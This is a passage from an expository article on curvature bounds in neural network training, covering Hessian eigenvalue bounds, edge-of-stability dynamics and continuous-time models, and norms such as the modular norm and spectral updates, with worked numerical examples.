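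The bound is exact when one eigenvalue is positive and all the others are zero. Omae and colleagues expect it to be close for neural networks because many studies have found a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero. But even a few large eigenvalues can make a difference. If k eigenvalues equal λ and the rest are zero, the bound is

λ · [k + √((D − 1)k(D − k))]/D,

which approaches √k · λ when D is much larger than k. Ten equal eigenvalues among a million thus make the bound 3.2 times too large, and a hundred make it ten times too large.

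Many small eigenvalues can also make the bound loose. Suppose a network's Hessian H has one eigenvalue of 100 and 100 million others, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. The small eigenvalues contribute a million to the trace of H², while the large one contributes only 10,000. The bound is the square root of this trace, about 1,005, which is ten times the sharpness.

### What the formula depends on

Omae and colleagues derive both traces for a classifier with one hidden layer, two classes and cross-entropy loss. The hidden units can use sigmoid, tanh, softplus or GELU, all of which are smooth. For example i, let xᵢ be the input, rᵢ the vector of hidden outputs, pᵢ the predicted probability of class 1 and δᵢ the difference between pᵢ and the true label, 0 or 1. Let vₙ be the output weight of hidden unit n, f the activation function and yᵢₙ the number that enters it. The trace of H is the sum over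 the examples of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 + ‖rᵢ‖²) + (1 + ‖xᵢ‖²) · [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σₙ vₙ² f′(yᵢₙ)² + δᵢ Σₙ vₙ f″(yᵢₙ)].

The terms with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) come from the Gauss–Newton term, and the term with δᵢ comes from the model-curvature term. Large output weights increase the trace through vₙ², which suggests that shrinking them would reduce sharpness. In the experiments, the bound tended to be higher when the output weights were larger, but it showed no clear relation to the size of the hidden weights. One likely reason is that large hidden weights push sigmoid units into the range where f′ and f″ are close to zero.

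The trace of H² is a sum over pairs of training examples. Each term contains the inner products of the two examples' inputs and of their hidden outputs, so the trace tends to be larger when the examples resemble one another. Similarly, the Gauss–Newton term is smaller when the examples' gradients are perpendicular. The sum takes a lot of computation for a large dataset, since a million examples form 10¹² ordered pairs.

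Omae and colleagues also conclude that more training data raises the bound. This depends on their defining the loss as the sum of the per-example losses instead of their average. Duplicating every example would double the summed loss and all the eigenvalues of its Hessian, but leave the average loss and its Hessian unchanged.

### The experiment with 13 parameters

The main experiment used a network with two inputs and three sigmoid hidden units, which has 13 parameters including biases. The task was to decide which of two overlapping Gaussian clouds a point came from, with 50 points for training and 1,000 for testing. Omae and colleagues drew 500 random starting points with every parameter between −10 and 10, a wide range meant to reach many different solutions. They ran gradient descent for up to 10,000 steps and counted a run as converged once the gradient norm fell below 0.1 per cent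 of its starting value. The 460 runs that converged gave 353 distinct critical points, where the gradient is approximately zero.

All the eigenvalues of a 13 × 13 matrix are easy to compute, so this experiment, unlike the transformer tests, compares the bound with the true value. The two were close at all 353 points and throughout the two training runs that ended with the highest and lowest bounds. Sharpness rose as the loss fell in the run that ended with the highest bound, but not in the other.

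Omae and colleagues looked for a link between the bound and test performance by comparing the 36 networks with the highest bounds to the other 317. They scored each network on the test data by macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which penalise both false positives and missed cases. The group with high bounds had a lower median score and a much wider spread, and the difference between the groups was significant at the 1 per cent level. The two networks with the highest bounds had badly distorted decision boundaries, while the two with the lowest had much smoother ones.

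The task favours this result because the best possible boundary is a straight line. The two clouds have the same circular shape and equal numbers of points, and the line misclassifies about 16 per cent of them. Any network that bends its boundary to fit the 50 training points more closely is fitting noise. The experiment shows that sharpness can indicate this kind of overfitting in a small network, but it does not show that this holds when the best boundary is complicated. The wider evidence on test error, which comes from larger networks, is mixed.

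Even within this model, a low bound does not rule out overfitting. Omae and colleagues prove that the bound tends to zero as the network's predictions on all training examples become correct and certain. The loss around an extremely overfitted network's parameters can therefore be very flat, and they advise caution about explaining generalisation by sharpness alone.

The network's small size also limits what the experiment can show about tightness. If no eigenvalue is negative, the bound for 13 parameters is at most 2.3 times the true value, reached when eight eigenvalues are equal and five are zero. With a million parameters, the worst case is half a million equal eigenvalues and half a million zeros, which makes the bound 500 times the true value. Real spectra are far from this extreme, but close agreement at 13 parameters is weak evidence of how much the bound would overshoot at a million.

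### Using the bound as a regulariser

An explicit bound has an explicit gradient, which gives the direction that lowers the bound fastest. In *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) derive this gradient for the same type of network and use it as a regulariser, a term added to the training objective to favour certain solutions. They call the method Hessian Spectral Range regularisation because it narrows the range of the eigenvalues. The bound multiplies the standard deviation of the eigenvalues by √(D − 1), so lowering it mainly draws the eigenvalues together. The largest tends to fall and the most negative tends to rise, which should help training avoid both sharp minima and saddle points.

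An older method, Hessian regularisation, penalises the trace, which can behave very differently from the Wolkowicz–Styan bound. At (0, 0) in the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the trace is zero, as it would be in a completely flat region, but the bound is 1. For any matrix with only two eigenvalues, the bound equals the larger one.

In Omae and colleagues' numerical experiments, the new regulariser outperformed Hessian regularisation. Its solutions were as flat as those from sharpness-aware minimisation, a widely used method that lowers the loss under the small weight change that raises it most. Sharpness-aware minimisation works on networks of any depth, but the new formulas apply only to networks with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss. Omae and colleagues therefore present the result mainly as a way to understand which features of the data and weights lead to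 flat minima.

Moving to a flatter point can leave the network's outputs unchanged. For example, the two-weight network has the same output everywhere on the curve ab = 1. A regulariser that only moves the weights along such a curve cannot improve the test score.

### Exact eigenvalues

Some very simple networks need no bound. Singh and Hofmann study a network with one input, one output and m hidden units, trained with squared loss on any number of examples. In the linear case, the output is (wᵀv)x, where v holds the hidden weights and w the output weights. Training therefore fits a line through the origin with slope u = wᵀv, but uses 2m parameters instead of one.

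Let s be the average of x² over the training examples and c the average of x times the error. Then m − 1 eigenvalues equal c and another m − 1 equal −c. The remaining two are

½ [T ± √(T² + 4c(c + 2su))], with T = s(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²).

The sharpness is the larger of these two. When the slope reaches its best value, c is zero and the only nonzero eigenvalue is T, so the sharpness equals the average squared input times the sum of the squared weights.

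This formula separates the causes of sharpness. If φ is the angle between w and v, and u is not zero, then

‖w‖² + ‖v‖² = (‖w‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2|u|/|cos φ|.

With s = 1 and u = 1, the sharpness at the best fit is 2 if w and v are equal. As in the two-weight network, it rises to 100.01 if they point the same way but have lengths 10 and 0.1. It is 20 if they have equal lengths but the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1. The network computes the same function in all three cases. A steeper target (larger |u|) also raises the sharpness, and no choice of weights can avoid this. Unequal lengths, misalignment and a steeper target all raise the sharpness itself, unlike the powers of ‖X‖ in the transformer bound.

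The exact eigenvalues can also test the Wolkowicz–Styan bound on a larger network. With 1,000 hidden units, a single example with input 1 and target 1, and perpendicular unit vectors w and v, the output is 0, so c = −1 and T = 2, and the sharpness is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The other eigenvalues include 999 copies of 1 and 999 copies of −1, which raise the bound to about 44.8. In this network, the bound is therefore loose early in training, but it becomes exact once the network fits its example, because only one eigenvalue is then non-zero.

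Singh and Hofmann extend the result to ReLU networks. When the input is a single number, a hidden unit is active only if the input has the same sign as the unit's weight. The network therefore splits into two linear networks, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and the formula applies to each, scaled by its share of the examples. With two or more input dimensions, different units can be active on overlapping sets of examples, so this separation generally fails.

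## The case that training sets the sharpness

The exact formulas for small linear networks give the sharpness at any setting of the weights, but training determines where the weights end up. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in most of the networks they trained with gradient descent, sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed near that value while the loss kept falling. On this view, a trained network's sharpness can't be predicted from its architecture alone, because it also depends on the learning rate. The descent lemma is also of little use for such a run, since its condition fails for most of the training.

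### Sharpness rises to 2/η

Cohen and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole training set and so has no sampling noise. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With squared loss and η = 2/600, sharpness rose almost continuously until the network classified 99 per cent of the images correctly, and it never reached 600. They called the tendency of sharpness to rise during training progressive sharpening.

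With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 well before the end of training. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature, and the oscillation grew as it would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped. On a quadratic, the run would have diverged, but here the loss soon began to fall again. It fluctuated from step to step but decreased over longer periods, while the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

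The same behaviour appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, in deep linear networks, in a transformer trained on text and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. Another experiment showed that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. When the learning rate was cut from η = 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

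There are exceptions. With cross-entropy, sharpness often drops near the end of training, because confident predictions shrink the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. In shallow or wide networks, and on easy datasets, sharpness may rise only a little, which fits the theory that very wide networks have a nearly constant tangent kernel. In some ReLU networks the instability begins slightly below 2/η, possibly because the gradient jumps at the kinks. Random batches, momentum and Adam change the threshold or the kind of curvature it applies to.

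### What this does to the descent lemma

At the edge of stability, the sharpness is at or above 2/η, so the descent lemma does not guarantee that the loss falls, yet training succeeds. Letting the bound on the sharpness grow with the gradient does not solve the problem if the resulting theorem still implies that the loss falls at every step, because in this regime it sometimes rises. Cohen and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness implies this.

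A user of the lemma could choose a learning rate small enough to avoid the edge, but training can then be very slow. Cohen and colleagues trained VGG with steps so small that they approximated gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows as η tends to zero. Sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay stable along this path, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. Training with η = 0.16 took 329 steps.

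A tighter bound would not close this gap. Even a perfect bound for the gradient-flow path could not be lower than 2,227.6, so it would allow a learning rate about 180 times smaller than 0.16. The faster run leaves that path when its sharpness reaches 2/0.16 = 12.5, and it never enters the sharpest regions. A perfect bound for the path it actually takes would be about 12.5, which allows a learning rate of about 0.16. The same calculation for another run at the edge of stability would return the learning rate already used for that run, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

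The usual rule also works poorly when the learning rate is adjusted during training. Cohen and colleagues set η to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which maximises the lemma's guaranteed drop in loss. The loss fell at every step, but training was much slower than with η fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why runs at the edge of stability do not diverge. A quadratic approximation of the loss treats the curvature as constant, so they add the cubic term of the Taylor expansion to capture how the oscillation changes the curvature.

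Let S be the sharpness and u the top eigenvector at a reference point where S = 2/η. If the weights are displaced from that point by x along u, the gradient is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It contains ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness, because S = uᵀHu and a small rotation of u does not change this value to first order. At the edge, x changes sign at every step, so the middle term nearly cancels over two steps, but the last term does not because x² is positive whatever the sign of x. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the last term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

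Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Under simplifying assumptions, each step changes x and y as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x and y → y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α = −∇L · ∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. Take η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000. The cycle has four stages:

1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα = 1 per step.
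2. Once it passes 200, the oscillation grows. At a sharpness of 205, x grows by 5 per cent per step.
3. At x = 0.01 the two forces on the sharpness balance. At x = 0.02 the downward push is four times as strong, and the sharpness falls by 3 per step.
4. When the sharpness drops below 200, the oscillation shrinks, and ordinary descent can raise the sharpness again.

The oscillation adds about x²/η to the loss, which is 0.01 at the balance point and 0.04 at x = 0.02, while gradient descent keeps lowering the loss along all the other directions. Damian and colleagues compare gradient descent with a method that takes ordinary gradient steps but projects the weights back to the set where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along u. The loss along this constrained path falls steadily, and gradient descent stays close to the path. This explains how the loss can fall in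 the long run while rising on individual steps.

The predictions were tested on a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, all with squared loss. A refined version of the equations tracked the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. In some other experiments, especially those with logistic loss, a condition on the fourth derivatives did not hold, and a more general version of the equations was needed.

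The proof covers much less than the experiments. It holds for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, which is 10 in the example above. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is unstable, but in practice several usually reach 2/η in turn, and the motion then becomes more chaotic. Because the proof assumes progressive sharpening, it explains why the sharpness stops rising but not why it rises.

### Self-stabilisation with two weights

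At a minimum of the two-weight network, ab = 1 and the sharpness is a² + b². With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so minima with a² + b² above 4 are unstable. The stable minima with positive weights have both weights between about 0.52 and 1.93.

Let r = ab − 1 be the error. Multiplying out one step of gradient descent shows that it changes the imbalance a² − b² by an exact factor:

a² − b² → (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

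At a minimum of the loss, the sharpness is √((a² − b²)² + 4), so a smaller imbalance between a² and b² means a flatter minimum. The reduction in imbalance is proportional to r², so errors of either sign contribute to it, as displacements of either sign do in the general theory.

The table shows a run that starts at (2.2, 0.5), close to an unstable minimum. The last column gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current point, which is the minimum with the same imbalance.

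| Step | Error r | Loss | Imbalance a² − b² | Sharpness of the matching minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 4.59 | 5.01 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.025 | 4.55 | 4.97 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.112 | 4.37 | 4.80 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.309 | 3.63 | 4.14 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.133 | 2.39 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.008 | 2.15 | 2.94 |

The error changes sign at every step and is negative at the odd steps. The loss peaks at step 7 at 0.44, almost 90 times its starting value. By then the imbalance has shrunk enough for the matching minimum to be stable, and the run converges to a point near (1.59, 0.63) with a sharpness of 2.93.

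The final sharpness is well below 4 because the loss is flat along the curve ab = 1, so ordinary descent does not push the sharpness back up there. In a large network, descent can usually lower the loss further by moving towards sharper regions, which keeps the sharpness close to the threshold.

### Three continuous-time models

Gradient flow is easier to analyse than gradient descent, but it does not depend on the learning rate and has no edge of stability. Three recent models replace gradient flow with equations for the slow drift that remains after averaging out gradient descent's oscillation.

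Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the average path by a differential equation, the central flow. When one eigenvalue is at the edge, the centre of the oscillation moves in the direction

−∇L − ½σ²∇S,

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The model sets σ² to the value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η, which is 2α/β in the notation above. With several unstable eigenvalues, σ² becomes a matrix, and finding it requires solving an optimisation problem at every moment. The loss at the centre decreases steadily, and the oscillation adds a separate amount to the loss of the actual weights. The derivation is informal, but the flow predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures closely over long runs.

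Regis and Chewi introduced Rod Flow in 2026. It treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. The centre of the rod follows the average of the gradients at the two ends, and a second equation governs the rod's length and direction. Evaluating the gradient at the ends removes the need for third derivatives.

For the loss 2.5w² − 0.25w⁴ and η = 0.5, Rod Flow predicts a stable rod centred at 0 with half-length 1. Gradient descent does alternate between 1 and −1, because the gradient at 1 is 4, which gives a step of 2. The sharpness at the centre is 5, above the threshold of 4, but the average curvature between the two ends is exactly 4.

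On three small neural networks, Rod Flow tracked gradient descent far more closely than gradient flow did. It was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on a fully connected network and a transformer. However, Regis and Chewi started all the flows only after gradient descent had settled at the edge of stability.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tested Rod Flow from the beginning of training and found that its sharpness kept rising past 2/η, as under gradient flow. Before the oscillation starts, the ordinary gradient determines the length of the rod, so crossing the threshold does not make the rod grow exponentially. Edge Flow uses the same average gradient for the centre but gives the size of the oscillation its own equation,

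dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

where one step of gradient descent takes a time η. A third equation turns the direction of the oscillation towards the top eigenvector.

Because x needs time to grow, the sharpness overshoots the threshold and then oscillates around it, as it does in gradient descent. The central flow misses the overshoot because it holds the sharpness at 2/η as soon as it gets there. Marion compared Edge Flow with gradient descent on a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, each trained on 1,000 images, once with squared loss and once with cross-entropy. Edge Flow followed the loss and the sharpness in all six cases, although the frequency of the oscillations depended on numerical settings. The only direct comparison with the central flow used the convolutional network with squared loss, where the two models predicted almost the same loss.

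Edge Flow also suggests a cause for the loss spikes when training reaches the edge. The smaller the oscillation is when the sharpness crosses 2/η, the longer it takes to grow large enough to counter the rise in sharpness. In the earlier example with α = 100, an oscillation that starts at 10⁻⁵ reaches the balance point of 0.01 when the sharpness is about 40 above the threshold. If it starts at 10⁻⁹, the overshoot is about 60. In Marion's tests on a small network, a larger starting oscillation reduced both the overshoot and the loss spike. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the top eigenvector could stabilize large training runs, but did not test this at scale.

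### Why sharpness rises in the first place

All three models treat progressive sharpening as a property of the loss and do not explain its cause. In the two-weight network, one cause is that the weights must grow to fit the target. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so starting from (0.5, 0), the sharpness rises from 1.13 to 2.02 as the output rises from 0 to 1. A larger target or a deeper network increases the effect. With target 4 and equal weights, the sharpness at the minimum is 8 for two weights in series and 32 for four.

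Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, extend this idea to realistic data. Their model is a linear network whose first layer is a vector of weights and whose later layers each have a single weight. They define the difficulty Q of a dataset as the squared length of the shortest weight vector that lets an ordinary linear model fit every label. For two layers and squared loss, they prove lower and upper bounds on the sharpness at any zero-loss minimum. The bounds depend on the data and on the imbalance between the layers, which gradient flow conserves. For the two-weight network, both bounds equal a² + b².

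An example with two perpendicular inputs, both with label 1, shows how difficulty affects sharpness. If both inputs have length 1, then Q = 2, and the sharpness at a minimum with balanced layers is 1.41. If the second input has length 0.1, then Q = 101, and the bounds place the sharpness between 5.07 and 5.12. Shrinking the second input more than triples the sharpness because the network needs larger weights to fit it. A bound based only on the largest input and a fixed limit on the weights would not capture this effect.

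In experiments on images of cats and dogs, sharpness in the minimal model rose more when there was more data or more layers, as Cohen and colleagues had found in ordinary networks. Q also grew with the number of examples in two image datasets and one speech dataset, and it helped predict the final sharpness of larger nonlinear networks. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks trained with cross-entropy, but Yoo and colleagues found no clear trend with width under squared loss.

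The minimal model also reproduces the edge of stability, including oscillations in sharpness that die down. In this model, the sharpness at which the drop begins depends on numerical precision, and higher precision can make the loss diverge. This fits Marion's account, in which rounding errors help start the oscillation.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, studied when progressive sharpening occurs. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps per run, with ten optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 1. They used batches of 4,096 images, so their results include a little sampling noise. They found three regimes:

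- At low learning rates, the sharpness ended below its initial value and the loss hardly fell.
- At intermediate learning rates, the final sharpness rose with the learning rate and the loss fell much faster.
- At high learning rates, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as at the edge of stability.

In the first two regimes, the choice of optimiser made almost no difference once Lee and Lee had accounted for momentum enlarging the steps. The sharpness followed a curve that depended on the architecture. Progressive sharpening occurred only when a run's final sharpness was above its initial sharpness, so a learning rate high enough to put the edge of stability below the initial sharpness prevented it.

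The boundary between the first two regimes depends partly on the fixed number of steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 200,000 steps cover only 0.02 units of gradient-flow time, compared with 200 units at 0.001. The low-rate runs therefore cover only the start of the path that the higher-rate runs follow. Their falling sharpness matches the brief initial drop that Cohen and colleagues sometimes observed.

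These results narrow the claim that training sets the sharpness. Before sharpness reaches the edge at 2/η, it depends on the architecture, the data, the starting weights and how far training has gone. The learning rate determines it only from that point on.

### What curvature bounds can still do

Defenders of curvature bounds can reply that the threshold of 2/η is itself a result about curvature. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, writes the change in the loss over a step d exactly as

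−(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηc),

where c is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. The loss falls if and only if c is below 2/η. So the descent lemma remains correct at the edge, but it replaces c with an upper limit that is too high to guarantee a decrease.

Adding up these changes over a run gives a formula for the average curvature along the steps, with each step weighted by its squared length:

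average c = 2/η − 2(total fall in the loss)/(sum of squared step lengths).

Litman concludes that training must drive the curvature towards 2/η from any starting point. This holds only if the squared step lengths add up to much more than η times the fall in the loss. For example, with η = 0.01 and a total fall of 1, the average curvature is 198 if the squared lengths add up to 1, close to the threshold of 200, but zero if they add up to 0.01. Smooth descent through a nearly flat region gives an average near zero, because each step lowers the loss by about ‖d‖²/η. The formula therefore implies that a long run of steps that mostly cancel must have curvature near 2/η, but it does not explain why a smooth run starts to oscillate.

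If training stays within a region, a bound on the sharpness there can also show that the run will never reach the edge of stability. This is most useful for wide networks and easy tasks, where the sharpness rises little and a learning rate small enough to avoid the edge need not make training slow.

For larger steps, proofs exist for restricted models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which gradient descent behaves much as it does on neural networks. They proved that, from a large region of starting points, gradient descent on this function converges to a minimum whose sharpness is just below 2/η. Marion lists other analyses of logistic regression, diagonal linear networks and simple two-layer networks. In logistic regression, large learning rates provably speed up convergence.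 But each proof relies on the special form of its loss, and none covers general deep networks.

A similar argument applies to the two-weight network. The factor 1 − η²r² lies between −1 and 1 whenever the error r is non-zero and smaller than √2/η in absolute value, so each step taken with such an error brings an unbalanced network closer to balance. With η = 0.5, this covers non-zero errors up to 2.8 in absolute value.

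Balancing the weights cannot help if even the flattest minimum is too sharp. The smallest sharpness of any minimum of this network is 2, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so no minimum is stable once η exceeds 1. Litman proves that two-layer linear networks of any width begin to have orbits that alternate between two points at η = 1. With η = 1.1, gradient descent started near (1, 1) settles into alternating between a = b = 1.116 and a = b = 0.815, so the loss never reaches zero. Ruling out a learning rate in this way requires a lower bound on the sharpness of the minima, because an upper bound can only show that a learning rate is safe.

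## The case for measuring curvature in other norms

The bounds in the previous sections measure a change in the weights by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some researchers think this is a poor measure for neural networks, because changes of equal length can have very different effects. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 100 × 100 weight matrix. Adding 0.1 to every diagonal entry is a change of length 1, and it moves the output by a tenth of the input's length. Adding 1 to a single diagonal entry also has length 1, but it can move the output by the input's full length. The spectral norm of the Hessian is the largest absolute curvature in any direction, so it accounts for the second kind of change even if the optimiser never makes one.

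### Pairing a curvature bound with a norm

The Frobenius norm ‖U‖_F of a weight update U is the Euclidean length of the vector of its entries. Its operator norm ‖U‖_op is its spectral norm, which we call by a different name to avoid confusion with the spectral norm of the Hessian. Both updates in the example have Frobenius norm 1, but their operator norms are 0.1 and 1.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. The operator norm is the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the nuclear norm, ‖U‖_*, is their sum.

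The descent lemma works with any norm N. If the curvature term δᵀHδ is at most Λ_N · N(δ)² for every change δ, at every point the step might cross, then the best step lowers the loss by at least

N*(G)²/(2Λ_N),

where G is the gradient. The dual norm N*(G) is the steepest slope that G gives along any direction with N equal to 1. Naganuma, Gomezjurado and colleagues (2026), in *Which Geometry on Which Layer?*, list three choices of norm that lead to familiar methods.

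| Norm of the step | Dual norm of the gradient | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | Frobenius | −G, as in gradient descent |
| Largest absolute entry | Sum of absolute entries | Minus the sign of each entry of G |
| Operator | Nuclear | Minus the polar factor of G |

The polar factor of G has the same singular directions as G, but all its non-zero singular values are 1. If G is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the first weight 30 times as far as the second, while a step along the polar factor moves both equally. Such a step is a spectral update. Muon, an optimiser for language models, takes roughly this kind of step. (Adam's rescaling of each parameter is another way to measure the step, and preconditioned sharpness is the matching curvature.)

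Switching from the Frobenius norm to the operator norm never lowers the curvature constant, because ‖U‖_op is at most ‖U‖_F. It can raise the constant by a factor of up to p, the smaller dimension of the weight matrix. The squared gradient norm can also increase by a factor of up to p, because the gradient is now measured in the nuclear norm instead of the Frobenius norm. The spectral step has the better guarantee only if the squared gradient norm increases by a larger factor than the constant.

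### The modular norm

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for a norm in which the curvature constant does not grow with the size of the network. It builds networks from modules, such as single layers, and gives each module its own norm. For a linear layer, it measures a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries, and a weight update by the largest factor by which it can multiply that size. With d_in inputs and d_out outputs, this factor equals the update's spectral norm times √(d_in/d_out).

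Each module also has a sensitivity, which limits how strongly its output responds to its input. A module is well-normed if it meets two conditions:

- A small change in its weights changes its output by at most the norm of that change.
- A small change in its input changes its output by at most the sensitivity times the size of that change.

A linear layer with sensitivity 1 meets both conditions if its input has size at most 1 and its weight matrix has norm at most 1.

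The modular norm of the whole network is the largest of the layers' norms after each has been multiplied by a scale factor. For two modules in series, with masses m₁ and m₂ and sensitivities s₁ and s₂, it is

max( s₂ · (m₁ + m₂)/m₁ · N₁(Δw₁), (m₁ + m₂)/m₂ · N₂(Δw₂) ).

The factor s₂ appears because the second module can magnify changes made by the first. The user chooses the masses, which determine each module's share of the learning. Combining two well-normed modules gives another well-normed module, so the rule extends to networks of any size.

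To bound curvature, Large and colleagues track three sharpness numbers for each module. The first, α, limits the second derivative of the output in the weights, γ limits it in the input, and β limits the mixed derivative. Even if only the weights matter in the end, β and γ are necessary because the weights of one module change the input of the next. If the outer loss has slope at most σ and curvature at most τ in the network's output, then

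|δᵀHδ| ≤ (σα + τ) · N(δ)²

for the loss Hessian H. This is the smoothness constant SK² + sΛ of the layer-by-layer method, with K = 1 because the network is well-normed.

Suppose both weights in the two-weight network stay between −1 and 1 and have equal mass. The modular norm of a change (Δa, Δb) is then twice the larger of |Δa| and |Δb|. The second derivative of ab along this change is 2ΔaΔb, which is at most half the squared norm, so α = ½. The loss ½(ab − 1)² has slope at most 2 and curvature 1 in the output, which gives a constant of 2 · ½ + 1 = 2. No smaller constant works, because at (1, −1) the change (½, −½) has norm 1 and δᵀHδ = 2. The layer-by-layer bound was loose for this network because it allowed both weights to move by the full amount at once, which the modular norm does allow.

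The weights must still stay in a limited region. At (10, 0.1) the second weight receives an input of 10, so the network is no longer well-normed. Large and colleagues make every module well-normed at the start of training but do not enforce this later. Rescaling-invariant sharpness, which would treat (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) alike, is a separate idea from research on generalisation.

They also prove a bound that does not depend on depth. Suppose a network consists of L copies of a well-normed module M with sensitivity 1, and each block outputs (L − 1)/L times its input plus 1/L times the output of M. The network's first sharpness number is then at most α + β + γ/3, where α, β and γ are M's sharpness numbers. If M is a linear layer, with α = γ = 0 and β = 1, the bound is 1 at any depth. The result relies on corrections that shrink as depth increases, as in the residual networks of Cont and colleagues.

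In the experiments, each layer's update was divided by its scaled norm, so that the learning rate alone determined how far each layer moved. The experiments covered small GPT-style language models, trained for 10,000 steps, and image classifiers on CIFAR-10, at various widths and depths. The best learning rate for normalised Adam changed little as the language models grew. With a learning rate tuned on a small model, normalised Adam and stochastic gradient descent also did better on larger models than the ordinary versions.

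The architecture may explain part of this, because even ordinary Adam transferred its learning rate better in Large and colleagues' version of GPT than in the widely used nanoGPT code. The experiments also provide little evidence about how tight the curvature bound is, because Large and colleagues found the learning rates by search and did not calculate them from σα + τ.

### Two bounds for one layer

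Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, derive a simple rule for when a spectral step has a better guarantee than a gradient step. Let W be the weights of one layer, and let the columns of A be the layer's inputs on n examples. For the loss ‖WA − Y‖_F²/(2n), where Y holds the targets, an update U changes the loss by exactly

⟨G, U⟩ + ‖UA‖_F²/(2n),

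where ⟨G, U⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. There are two ways to bound the curvature term by separating U from A:

‖UA‖_F² ≤ ‖A‖_op² · ‖U‖_F² and ‖UA‖_F² ≤ ‖A‖_F² · ‖U‖_op².

The first gives the constant Λ_F = ‖A‖_op²/n for gradient descent, and the second gives Λ_op = ‖A‖_F²/n for spectral steps. The guaranteed drops in the loss are therefore ‖G‖_F²/(2Λ_F) and ‖G‖_*²/(2Λ_op). Dividing the second by the first gives

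(‖G‖_*²/‖G‖_F²) ÷ (‖A‖_F²/‖A‖_op²).

The first bracket is the nuclear rank of the gradient, and the second is the stable rank of the inputs. Both roughly count the singular values that matter. If a matrix has k equal non-zero singular values, both ranks equal k, while if it has one dominant singular value, its stable rank is close to 1. The spectral step has the better guarantee when the nuclear rank of G exceeds the stable rank of A.

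Suppose the squared singular values of A, divided by n, are one value of 100 and a hundred values of 1. Then Λ_F = 100, Λ_op = 200 and the stable rank is 2. Let G have 50 nonzero singular values, all equal to 0.1, so that ‖G‖_F² = 0.5, ‖G‖_*² = 25 and the nuclear rank is 50. The guaranteed drop is 0.5/200 = 0.0025 for the gradient step and 25/400 = 0.0625 for the spectral step. The spectral step's guaranteed drop is therefore 25 times as large.

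In this case the spectral step's whole advantage is its length. Because the non-zero singular values of G are equal, its polar factor is a multiple of G, and both steps go in the same direction. Gradient descent with learning rate 1/Λ_F moves by −0.01G, while the spectral step is −0.25G. The Frobenius bound allows for a curvature of 100 along G, because an update could act only on the dominant direction of the inputs. But G acts equally on 50 directions, so the operator bound limits the curvature along G to 200/50 = 4. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 would do just as well on this step, but it would diverge along the dominant direction, where it is stable only for learning rates below 2/100. If the singular values of G differ, the spectral step also differs in direction from the gradient descent step, moving relatively further where the gradient is weak.

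A step with a better guarantee does not always lower the loss more. With this loss, the curvature term is never negative, so a gradient step with learning rate 1/Λ_F can lower the loss by at most twice its guaranteed amount. The spectral step therefore lowers the loss at least as much as the gradient step if the nuclear rank is at least twice the stable rank. In the example, it lowers the loss at least 12.5 times as much.

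### Where the rule favours spectral steps

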